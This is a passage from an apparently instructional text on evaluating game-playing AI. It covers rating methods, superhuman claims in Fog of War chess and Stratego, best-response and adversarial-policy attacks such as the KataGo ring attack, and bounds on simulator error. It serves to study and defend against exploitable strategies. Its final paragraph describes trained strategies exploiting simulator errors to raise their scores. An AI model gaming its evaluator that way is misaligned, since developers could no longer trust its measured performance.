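The multidimensional Elo of Balduzzi and colleagues keeps Elo ratings and corrects for cycles by also giving each player a pair of numbers (a, b). The predicted log-odds that player i beats player j are the rating difference plus a_i × b_j − b_i × a_j. For the 70% cycle, the three pairs form the corners of an equilateral triangle around zero, and the predictions are exactly 70%. In the Go example, the method identifies the likelier winner in all three pairings. It improves the predictions, but it doesn't determine which player an evaluator should prefer.

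Nash averaging, from the same paper, does produce a ranking. It treats the table of results as a game in its own right:

1. Convert each win rate into log-odds, so that 70% becomes 0.85 and 30% becomes −0.85.
2. Imagine two managers who each pick a player from the pool, or a random mix of players. A manager's payoff is the log-odds that their pick wins.
3. Find the equilibrium of the managers' game. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
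4. Score every player by its average log-odds against the equilibrium mix.

In the cycle, the equilibrium mix is one third of each player and everyone scores 0, which is right because nobody is best. If a second copy of C joins, the two copies share C's third and everyone still scores 0. Under Elo, the extra C would lift B 70 points above A, even though A usually beats B. In the other pool, X beats everybody, so both managers pick X. The scores are each player's log-odds of beating X: 0 for X, −0.85 for Y and −1.39 for W, however many copies of W there are.

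The choice of weights can determine whether a program counts as superhuman. Balduzzi and colleagues applied a version of the method to 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. Several programs had appeared to outperform humans, but with Nash averaging the human tied with the best programs. They concluded that the set contained too many games that suited current programs and too few that tested specifically human skills.

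One weakness of Nash averaging is that a tiny change in the results can move all the weight from one player to another. Say X and Y are nearly even, and each does as well against W as before. If X wins 51% of its games against Y, all the weight is on X and W scores −1.39. If X wins 49%, all the weight moves to Y and W's score falls to −2.94. It takes about 9,600 games to tell a 51% win rate from an even match.

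The method also works only for two-player zero-sum games, as Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) point out in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*. For markets and negotiations, evaluators can use an older measure, regret against an equilibrium of the tested strategies:

regret of s = (best payoff any tested strategy gets against the equilibrium) − (payoff of s against the equilibrium)

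Wellman and colleagues study a small auction in which three bidders compete for three items, sold one after another. Each bidder always offers a fixed share of what the next item would add to their winnings, either 30%, 50% or 70%. They simulate every combination 10,000 times and find only one equilibrium in which nobody randomises. In it, all three bidders offer 30% and each earns 51.5. A bidder who switches to 50% earns 44.2, and one who switches to 70% earns 28.9. The regret of each strategy is the amount lost by switching to it, which is 7.3 for 50% and 22.6 for 70%. In two-player zero-sum games, ranking strategies by this regret is equivalent to Nash averaging.

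Some games have several equilibria, and a strategy's regret depends on which one the analyst uses. In the concert example, choosing Stravinsky gives the person who prefers Bach a regret of 0 if the other person is going to Stravinsky and 3 if the other person is going to Bach.

Alpha-Rank avoids having to choose an equilibrium by borrowing a model from evolutionary biology. Picture a population of m individuals who all use the same strategy. One individual switches to another strategy, picked at random from the pool. The new strategy then either takes over the whole population or dies out. The probability that it takes over is

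(1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−αmd))

where d is its payoff advantage over the old strategy and α is the strength of selection. If d is zero, the probability is 1/m. When α is large, a better strategy almost always takes over and a worse one almost never does. As this repeats, the population keeps moving from strategy to strategy, and alpha-Rank scores each strategy by the share of time the population spends on it in the long run. Analysts raise α until the ranking stops changing.

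Wellman and colleagues report the result for 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero, saved at different points in training. The version saved 99.4% of the way through training ranked first, with a score of 0.39. But the version saved at 86.4% ranked fifth, ahead of several with more training, so the newest version isn't always the best choice.

Here are the three methods applied to the pools described above, with one population and strong selection for alpha-Rank:

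| Pool | Elo | Nash averaging | Alpha-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C in a cycle | All equal | All equal | A third each |
| The same with a second C | B 70 points above A | All equal | A 20%, B 40%, each C 20% |
| X, Y and one W | X 72 points above Y | X first | X nearly 100% |
| X, Y and ten Ws | Y 124 points above X | X first | X nearly 100% |

Alpha-Rank is robust to the weak players but not to the second C. With two Cs, a newcomer is twice as likely to be a C, and C beats A, so the population leaves A twice as often. Only Nash averaging is unaffected by copies in every row.

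All of these methods need accurate win rates. Rowland and colleagues worked out how many games are enough to get alpha-Rank's order right. For ten programs whose win rates against any given opponent differ by at least five percentage points, their formula guarantees the correct ranking 95% of the time after about 7,200 games per pairing. They also propose a procedure that saves games by stopping a pairing once its result is clear. People can't play thousands of games overnight as programs can, so rankings that include humans usually have much wider margins of error.

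### Players outside the pool

No rating method can account for a strategy that nobody entered. In the auction, offering 30% has zero regret only compared with offering 50% or 70%. Wellman and colleagues later tried 40% against two bidders offering 30%, and it earned 50.5, slightly less than the 51.5 earned by offering 30%. But their pool contained no offer below 30%, so a bidder offering 20% might still do better than everyone in it.

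A larger pool helps only if it adds different kinds of players. Ten thousand versions from one training run may all share the same blind spot, in which case matches among them won't reveal it. Go programs that outrank every human, for instance, have lost to attackers trained to beat them. The problem is worse in security, where real adversaries have good reason to stay out of the pool. A patrol schedule could rank first when tested against fifty simulated attackers and still fail against a real one whose plan resembles none of theirs.

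### A superhuman result in Fog of War chess

Recent claims of superhuman play rest on matches against the strongest available people. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, tested their program Obscuro in three stages. It first scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program. It then played 117 games against people with online ratings between 1450 and 2006. Zhang and Sandholm excluded 17 of these games because of problems such as disconnections, opponents leaving early and opponents clearly losing on purpose. Obscuro won 97 of the remaining 100. Counting all 17 excluded games as losses would lower its win rate to 83%.

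The last test was a 20-game match against the top-ranked player, whose rating was 2318. The games took place over two days, so the human could study the first ten overnight. Obscuro won 16 and lost 4. If the two were evenly matched, the probability of a result at least this lopsided in either direction would be 0.0118.

That is good evidence that Obscuro was the stronger player, but much weaker evidence of the size of its lead. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 56% to 94%. Zhang and Sandholm convert the score into a lead of 241 Elo points, but the same interval puts the lead anywhere from 44 to nearly 490 points.

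The conditions also limit the claim. Each player had three minutes plus two seconds a move, the most popular time control for this game online. Obscuro might do better or worse against a person with an hour to think. The site listed 19,150 active players of the variant in April 2025, far fewer than play ordinary chess, so the variant's best human player has probably faced less competition than a chess champion.

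One of Obscuro's features shows how a program can win more matches without being harder to exploit. A player with hidden information needs to randomise, since an opponent who can predict its moves can take advantage of them. Obscuro deliberately limits its randomness by choosing among at most three moves. This version scored 70.2% over 1,000 games against one without the limit, so by match results the limit is clearly an improvement. But its opponent in those games wasn't studying Obscuro's habits. An opponent with months to learn them might benefit from the reduced randomness, and the match score doesn't measure that.

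### A superhuman result in Stratego

Stratego is a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) tested their program Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85% when draws count as half a win.

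Several features of the match favoured the human. The 20 games took place over three weeks, which gave him time to prepare between them. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, so he could keep exploiting any weakness he found. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, called this one-sided adaptation a large handicap for the program. The human player also received $1,000 for taking part, $100 more for each win and $50 for each draw.

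Sokota and colleagues report a p-value below 0.00026 from a one-sided test on the 16 games that had a winner. The 95% interval for Ataraxos's share of such games is 70% to 99.8%. The calculation treats the games as independent and identical, like coin tosses, but they say the games were far from that because Niemeijer was adapting from one to the next. If he had found a reliable trick in the nineteenth game, the overall score would barely have changed, but his chances in later games would have been much better.

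They also brought Ataraxos to the 2025 world championship, where it won 38 of 40 games against attendees. These games tested it against a wider range of opponents and styles than one champion can provide. In Barrage, a shorter variant with eight pieces a side, their program won all four 50-game series it played against three of the four top-ranked players.

Their training charts use Elo, but they call it a flawed measure for Stratego. Good play is heavily randomised, so the gap between two players can be smaller than one would expect from their results against a third player. The gaps between X, Y and W fail to add up in the same way.

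### How much twenty games can reveal

A 20-game match can reliably detect only a large advantage. If there are no draws, a program needs at least 15 wins for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. A program with a 60% chance of winning each game has only a 13% chance of winning that many. A program may therefore be better than its opponent even if the result is close.

Such a match is even less likely to reveal rare mistakes. If a program badly mishandles a position that comes up once in fifty games, there is a 67% chance that the position never appears in a 20-game match. If it does appear and the program loses because of it, the loss will look like any other. Occasional losses are normal in games with hidden information, and Zhang and Sandholm note that even a perfect equilibrium player would sometimes lose to one who moves at random. But an opponent who knows about the weakness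 can try to steer every game towards it, so the program's average score against people who don't know about it is a poor guide to how it would do against someone who does.

A match also provides no evidence about contests with different rules. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, suggests that the system could someday help people make real decisions when some information is hidden. Sokota and colleagues limit this prospect to problems for which people can build fast and accurate simulators. Stratego meets that condition because its rules define the whole environment, but a military campaign doesn't.

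### The Mindgame tournament

The US Marine Corps has planned a test closer to military use. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that service members will play against an AI from the company Strategy Robot in wargames with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Reservists, government civilians and defence contractors could also apply. The test is scheduled to run from December 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027, and no results were public by December 5.

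The games use Command Professional Edition, a commercial program that simulates military engagements from the end of the Second World War onwards. According to the Marine Corps announcement, the AI adjusts its strategy during the game. Human players get a review tool, built on a large language model, that uses data from their games to help them find their strengths and weaknesses. The best performers win prizes.

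Winning most of its games would show that the AI beats the people who entered, in the chosen scenarios and under the software's rules. Whether this amounts to superhuman play depends on how strong the entrants are. Stratego has world championships and decades of rankings to identify its best players, but no comparable list exists of the best commanders of a carrier strike group. The organisers could get a stronger field by inviting the top finishers from other military wargaming tournaments.

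They would also need to separate the AI's skill from the advantage of its side. If one side wins a scenario 70% of the time between equal players, an AI that always played that side would win 70% of its games against equally skilled opponents. In the qualifying rounds of another tournament, the Commandant's Cup, Marine Corps University has each pair play two games at once, with the players on opposite sides in the second game. Doing the same in Mindgame would make the win rate much easier to interpret.

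Even a decisive victory would not show that the AI's plans would work in a real battle, because the software may contain errors and real enemies can do things it doesn't model. A victory would also not show that the AI is hard to exploit, although players would have four months to look for a weakness, which is longer than Niemeijer had, and could share what they found. A player who found a plan that repeatedly beat the AI would prove that the AI has a weakness, at least inside the software, even if the AI won every other game in the tournament.

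## Searching for an opponent that beats the strategy

Evaluators can freeze a strategy and then compute or train an opponent solely to beat it, rather than wait for a tournament player to find a plan that does.

Suppose a program plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. Against a player who chooses at random it breaks even, however long they play. But an evaluator who knows the three probabilities can work out what each constant reply would earn:

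- rock: 0.3 − 0.3 = 0
- paper: 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1
- scissors: 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1

Paper is the best response, and the program loses 0.1 a round to it on average. Someone who couldn't see the probabilities could still discover this by playing paper every round, but it would take about 280 rounds before the expected profit was two standard errors above zero.

### Why the exact answer is usually out of reach

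Freezing one side turns the game into a one-player problem, because the frozen program is then part of the environment. Timbers and colleagues report that a computer can solve this problem exactly in 30 microseconds for Leduc poker, a toy game.

Computing an exact best response is only just feasible in two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet and there are about 10^14 decision points. The no-limit game has about 10^160 decision points, and a computer that handled a billion billion of them a second would need more than 10^134 years. Go is larger still. In such games, evaluators have to settle for an opponent that beats the strategy, without knowing whether a better one exists.

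### Local best response in poker

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap search for two-player no-limit hold'em. Each player has two private cards, and there are four rounds of betting as shared cards appear. Their method, local best response, plays real hands against the frozen program and chooses its own actions as follows:

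1. List every pair of cards the program might hold. At the start all pairs are equally likely, except those that include the searcher's own cards.
2. After each action by the program, multiply the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would have acted that way with it. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. Calculate the searcher's chance of winning against these hands if both sides only check or call from now on.
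4. Use this to estimate the profit from calling and from each possible bet, allowing for the chance that the program folds.
5. Take the most profitable action, or fold if none has a positive expected profit.

Step 2 makes the method powerful. If strong and weak hands are equally likely, and the program raises with 80% of its strong hands and 20% of its weak ones, then its hand is 80% likely to be strong after a raise. The searcher can calculate this exactly because it can query the program for what it would do with any cards.

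When there is no bet to match, the estimate in step 4 is

value of betting b = f × pot + (1 − f) × (w × (pot + b) − (1 − w) × b)

Here f is the chance that the program folds, and w is the searcher's chance of winning against the hands the program doesn't fold. Suppose the pot is 100 chips and the searcher has a 35% chance of winning, so checking is worth 35 chips. If the searcher bets 100, the program folds 60% of the time, and the searcher wins 20% of the remaining hands. The bet is then worth 60 + 0.4 × (40 − 80) = 44 chips, so the searcher bluffs.

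Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the annual computer poker competition, including those that finished second and third in 2016. All four had solved a simplified version of poker that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, the average of the two forced bets. With 97.5% confidence, the right opponent could win more than 3,180 thousandths per hand from each of the four programs, over four times as much. Each match among the top three programs of 2016 was decided by fewer than 24 thousandths per hand, less than 1% of the 3,180.

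The table shows each program's losses to local best response in thousandths of a big blind per hand. A negative number means the program won. In the last two columns, the searcher only checked or called during the first two betting rounds. The "four actions" are folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. The figures for DeepStack, which beat professionals, come from Schmid's *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021).

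| Program | Searcher may only fold or call | Four actions | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 |

Lisý and Bowling added a program called Full Cards to find the source of the losses. It tells every hand apart but plans for only the four actions. When the searcher used the same four actions, it lost 536. This smaller game made it possible to calculate a true best response exactly, and that response would have won 90. When the searcher used 56 bet sizes, many of which Full Cards had never planned for, it won 2,403.

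Unlike a true best response, the method can also do worse when it has more options. With 56 bet sizes, it won 4,675 from Hyperborean 2014 if it waited until the third round to bet, but only 574 if it could bet from the start. It looks just one action ahead, so it bets too much too early.

DeepStack's result is encouraging because it beat a search that had beaten the five other programs. In *OpenHoldem*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) also ran local best response against their poker program, which had learned entirely by reinforcement learning, and the search lost by 336 over 40,000 hands. They take this as a sign of low exploitability, though not as proof that the program is flawless. The result is weak evidence by itself, since Full Cards beat local best response by a larger margin in one setting and lost to it heavily in another.

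### Training the opponent

Local best response assumes that both sides will only check or call for the rest of the hand, a shortcut specific to poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced this shortcut with learning, so their method can work in almost any two-player zero-sum game. Their attacker trains by reinforcement learning against the target, whose strategy is frozen. It combines a neural network, which estimates how good a situation is, with a search through possible continuations. During the search, it samples the target's replies from the target's strategy. If the game has hidden cards, it also samples those in proportion to how likely they are given the target's play so far.

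Learning an opponent takes a lot of computation. In Leduc poker it took 150 seconds, five million times as long as the exact calculation. For a large game such as Go, Timbers and colleagues used 68 specialised chips for a day.

Researchers attacked versions of AlphaZero that they had trained themselves, in Go and in chess. In Go, the attacker learned to beat AlphaZero reliably, though learning took longer when AlphaZero had more time to search. The attacker won by exploiting the way computers score a finished game. Human players would have removed the stones that had no chance of survival and declared AlphaZero the winner. Evaluators therefore need to look at how an attacker wins before interpreting its wins.

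In chess, the attacker beat a version of AlphaZero from early in its training but failed against later ones. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker never won a game by accident and so had nothing to learn from. Yet the program it failed to beat was not especially strong, since it could beat the chess engine Stockfish at level 5 but not at any higher level.

They also argue that how hard it is to find an exploit can be more informative than exploitability itself. In chess, a strong program with one obscure losing line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. But an attacker needs far more training to beat the strong program.

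Other methods look for weaknesses without training an attacker. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for a varied set of situations where a strategy goes wrong.

### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) targeted KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Their attacker was limited to legal moves, but it could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, both in training and when choosing its moves. It had no access to the network's weights, and KataGo did not learn from the games.

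The attacker started as a random network, which would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early, weak version and moved on to a stronger one whenever the attacker won more than half its games. After the attacker reached the strongest version, they gradually increased the number of positions KataGo examined before each move, which Go programmers call visits. The attacker trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

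The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the attacker lost all the next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against this repaired version and got an attacker that won in a completely different way. The attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo could save the ring but doesn't detect the danger. Its estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

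This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. Training it took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, already won 94% of its games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits.

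The attacker is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the program that beats KataGo.

The attack also worked on two superhuman programs that the attacker had never played before. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs.

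People got better results with the attacker's method. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games, then played without computer help and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a public Go server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other people have since used the method against several more programs, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as simple enough for an amateur.

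### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began running a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they alternately trained KataGo to resist the latest attacker and the attacker to beat the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. The other was a new program built on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods step by step, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large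 rings.

| Defence | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra positions, December 2023 version | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 version | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 version | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Attacker from outside the series | 512 | 81% |
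| Nine-round arms race | Attacker from outside the series | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, but in the gift attack KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking one back. The attacker from outside the arms race used less than 5% as much computing as the defended program. The result for the vision transformer makes KataGo's type of network an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only an opponent that shares its misconceptions.

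The defences did increase the computing needed for a successful attack, and defending against a fixed attack took little computing. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. A Go program might therefore become secure if researchers could find enough different attacks with less computing. For now the attacker has the advantage, because an attacker needs only one undefended route, as *Position* (2025) observes of machine-learning defences generally.

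### What has happened since

The May 2024 network is the latest that Tseng and colleagues attacked, so their results don't show how well the ring attack works on current versions. Human players still consider the weakness real. In August 2026 Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the strongest programs by "playing dumb", with messy moves that the AI follows until it collapses. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he said this works even when the AI gets nine extra stones. He described the method in general terms and gave no results against a particular version.

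KataGo remains extremely strong against normal play. 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, winning the last game by 11.5 points. But he had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points. According to the newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. In the second game he tried to protect his lead with solid play. The best player in the world needed two extra stones to win with normal play, whereas a much weaker player who knew the ring attack had given the program a nine-stone head start and won. The two players faced different versions of the program, but the contrast still shows that a program's strength in ordinary games is a poor guide to its worst case.

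### Why finding a weakness proves more than failing to find one

A single successful attacker settles the question of whether a weakness exists. Because the best response does at least as well as any attacker anyone has found,

exploitability of s ≥ (attacker's payoff against s) − (opponent's equilibrium payoff)

In Go, if the players alternate colours, equilibrium play wins half the games. An attacker that wins 97.3% therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47.3 percentage points, out of a possible 50. The only uncertainty is sampling error, about one point over 1,000 games. The bound holds regardless of how the attacker was found or how badly it plays against everyone else.

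A failed search gives no upper bound on how much an opponent could win. In the 40/30/30 example, an evaluator who tried only rock and scissors would find no profitable reply and might declare the program safe. KataGo's training was a search for moves that beat KataGo, but after about 57 million games KataGo was still vulnerable to the ring attack.

A failed search is more reassuring if the search was likely to find a serious weakness when one existed. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a strategy has such a weakness. A failed search lowers that chance to 44% if the search would find the weakness 20% of the time, and to 9% if it would find it 90% of the time.

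Evaluators can estimate a search's strength by trying it on strategies with known weaknesses. The best possible opponent would win about 50 big blinds per hand from a poker player who always calls. Lisý and Bowling's method won 34 when it could bet from the start, 49 when it waited until the third round to bet, and nothing when it could only fold or call. Timbers and colleagues compared the two kinds of search in a smaller version of poker. Local best response found 99% of the possible gain against a player who always calls and 65% against one who acts at random, while the learned attacker found 69% and 99%. Since each search missed about a third of the possible gain against one of the players, running both is better than relying on one.

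These test cases are much simpler than a superhuman program, so a search method that passes them may still miss subtler flaws. A harder test would be to run a new method on the 2022 version of KataGo and see whether it finds the ring attack.

A failed search can easily mislead, as the arms-race results show. The last attacker in the series won 42% of its games against the program at 65,536 visits. The attacker from outside the series won only 4% against the same program at 4,096 visits, and more training didn't help. Someone who stopped searching after that second result could have wrongly concluded that the defence worked whenever the program could search for long enough.

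### Opponents who can't freeze the system

Real adversaries rarely have this kind of access. A terrorist can't test attacks on an airport's scheduling program a million times, whereas Wang and colleagues' attacker could freely query a copy of KataGo that never changed. KataGo had been public since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. This suggests that ordinary opponents may take years to find such a flaw, if they ever do.

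But an opponent doesn't need the access if someone else has already used it to find a weakness. Weaknesses can transfer between systems, and people can learn them. An adversary could train an attacker on a similar public system, or on a stolen copy, and then try it on the real target. In the Go experiments, an automatic attacker's win rate fell from 97% to about 5%, which suggests that it loses most of its effectiveness when transferred this way. The attack remains much more effective when used by a person who understands why it works.

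Evaluators should therefore treat a successful search as a measure of what a well-informed opponent could do. How soon a real opponent could do it depends on how similar public systems are to the owner's, how closely outsiders can watch the strategy in use and how often the owner changes it. But the owner has access that outsiders lack, and can search first. Live exercises with mock attackers at airports serve the same purpose, though they allow far fewer attempts.

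For a patrol schedule, the search may be easy. If an attacker only has to choose one of a few dozen targets, a computer can calculate the expected payoff at each and pick the highest. The result is an exact best response within the model, but it is only as reliable as the model's estimates of what attackers want and what patrols can stop.

### More players and shared interests

The definition of a weakness is less clear outside two-player zero-sum games. In a zero-sum game, the opponent who does best for itself also does the most harm to us, but in other games these can be different opponents. In the concert example, suppose one person always goes to hear Bach, their favourite. A search for the other person's best response would find someone who goes too, which gives the Bach-lover the best possible result, 3. A search for the most harmful opponent would find someone who goes to Stravinsky,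 which leaves both with 0. In a negotiation, the evaluator has to decide which of these opponents to look for, based on what the other side probably wants.

When a game has more than two players, opponents can collude. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three choose at random, each has an expected payoff of 0, and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. But if two of them agree always to choose heads, the third, still choosing at random, differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 per round. A search that trains one attacker at a time would never find this, so evaluators need to train the attackers together whenever real opponents could coordinate.

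In a game with more than two players, an opponent that beats a strategy still reveals a real danger. But its winnings no longer measure how far the strategy falls short of a safe one, because a safe strategy may not exist.

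## Simulators in place of the real environment

The searches for a winning opponent took place in games that a computer can reproduce exactly. Nobody can reproduce an airport or an office network exactly, so evaluators test the strategy in a simulator that approximates the real environment. Simulated runs are cheap and put nobody at risk, but the strategy may perform differently in reality than in the simulator.

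### Two sources of error

An evaluator usually runs the strategy many times against modelled opponents and averages the payoffs. The average relates to the strategy's real value as follows:

real value = simulated average + sampling error + simulation gap

More runs reduce the sampling error but not the simulation gap, which is the difference between the strategy's value in reality and its value in the simulator. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, the average of 10,000 runs has a standard error of 0.05. If the simulator overrates the strategy by 10 points, that average will still be about 10 points too high.

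In Generals.io, the simulated board matched 10,000 real games on every cell, so only the choice of opponents could make simulated results differ from real ones. Most simulators are less accurate, and small errors can add up over a long contest.

### How far off the score can be

Suppose a strategy acts for H steps and earns between 0 and 1 at each, so its total is at most H. The simulator gets the rewards right but the probabilities of what happens next slightly wrong. The usual measure of this error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any event. If a guard notices an intruder 30% of the time in reality and 29% in the simulator, and nothing else differs, the distance is 0.01. Let e be the largest distance in any situation. The bound on the gap then takes five steps:

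1. Reality and the simulator start in the same situation, so the expected reward at step 1 is the same.
2. By step 2, the probabilities of being in each situation differ by at most e.
3. Every later step carries over the existing difference and adds at most e, so at step t the difference is at most (t − 1)e.
4. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the expected reward at step t also differs by at most (t − 1)e.
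5. Adding up all the steps gives 0 + e + 2e + … + (H − 1)e.

The sum is

simulation gap ≤ eH(H − 1)/2

With e = 0.01 and H = 50, the bound is 12.25 points out of a possible 50. To guarantee an error of at most one point, e would have to be about 0.0008. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the bound grows with the square of the contest's length, and that errors in the rewards matter less. A reward error of 0.01 per step adds at most half a point over 50 steps.

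The bound is too pessimistic for long contests. Step 3 lets the difference grow without limit, although two sets of probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, keep track of the overlap instead, meaning the probability that reality and the simulator share. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − e of it. In a contest of H steps, this gives

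simulation gap ≤ H − (1 − (1 − e)^H)/e

The table compares the two bounds for e = 0.01.

| Steps | Simple bound | Tighter bound | Tighter bound as share of maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 4% |
| 50 | 12.25 | 10.5 | 21% |
| 200 | 199 | 113 | 57% |
| 500 | 1,247.5 | 401 | 80% |

Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound is possible, using an example with two states. A version of it could occur in network defence. Suppose a defender earns 1 for each step in which no intruder is in the network. In the simulator no intruder ever gets in, so the defender scores 50. In the real network, an intruder has a 1% chance of getting in at each step and then stays for good. The real score averages 39.5, so the gap is 10.5, the most the bound allows. If the defender always removed the intruder one step after it got in, the same 1% error would lower the score by only about half a point.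 The bound gives the largest possible gap, but the actual gap depends heavily on whether mistakes are reversible.

When developers use the simulator to choose a strategy, its scores may be too low for the strategy that is best in reality and too high for the one it ranks first. Lobel and Parr show that the chosen strategy can therefore fall short of the best real strategy by as much as twice the bound, or 21 points out of 50 in this example.

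### What e has to cover

The value of e has to hold in every situation the strategy reaches. Developers often measure a simulator's accuracy on recorded data, which gives an average over the situations an older strategy reached. Suppose a simulator is exactly right in 99% of the recorded situations and completely wrong in the other 1%, so its average error is 0.01. If a new strategy spends all its time in the situations the simulator gets wrong, the error is 1 at every step, and the bound allows a gap of 49 points out of 50.

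What happens next also depends on the opponent, so e has to include errors in predicting the opponent's behaviour. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) derives a bound in which errors in the opponent model add to errors in the simulator's rules. If the rules are off by at most d and the opponent's action probabilities by at most q, e can be as large as d + q. Each additional opponent adds its own q. A simulator with perfect physics and an opponent model that is off by 0.1 has an e of 0.1, and over 50 steps even the tighter bound allows a gap of 40 points.

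Opponents who adapt can make q much larger. In the two-gate airport example, every attacker switched gates once the guard's schedule changed. A simulator built from the old records would have predicted the wrong gate for all of them, so q would have been 1.

### Guarantees for games built from simulator runs

Game theorists can give exact guarantees for equilibria they compute from simulator runs. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) studies games whose payoffs are known only through noisy simulator results. Its algorithms run each combination of strategies many times, as in the auction example, and put the average payoffs in a table.

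Suppose every average in the table is within ε of the simulator's true expected payoff. At an equilibrium of the table, the average could be ε too high for a player's current strategy and ε too low for another, so a player could gain at most 2ε by switching in the simulated game. They also prove that each exact equilibrium of the simulated game is an equilibrium of the table to within 2ε, so the table doesn't miss any.

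The number of runs is large but manageable. For two players with ten strategies each and payoffs between 0 and 1, a standard calculation gives about 45,000 runs per combination of strategies, or 4.5 million in total, to estimate all 200 payoffs at once with an ε of 0.01 and 95% confidence. One of the algorithms needs fewer because it stops sampling payoffs once it has estimated them well enough.

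All of this applies only to the simulated game. The same theorem would cover the real game if someone knew the largest difference between real and simulated payoffs over all combinations, including those nobody has played. If that difference were 0.1, a player in the real game might gain up to 0.22 by switching. Another 4.5 million runs would hardly change this figure, because they would reduce only ε.

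### Strategies that exploit the simulator

Training tends to find the simulator's errors, because an error that favours the strategy raises its score just as good play does. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) call this simulator exploitation in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*.

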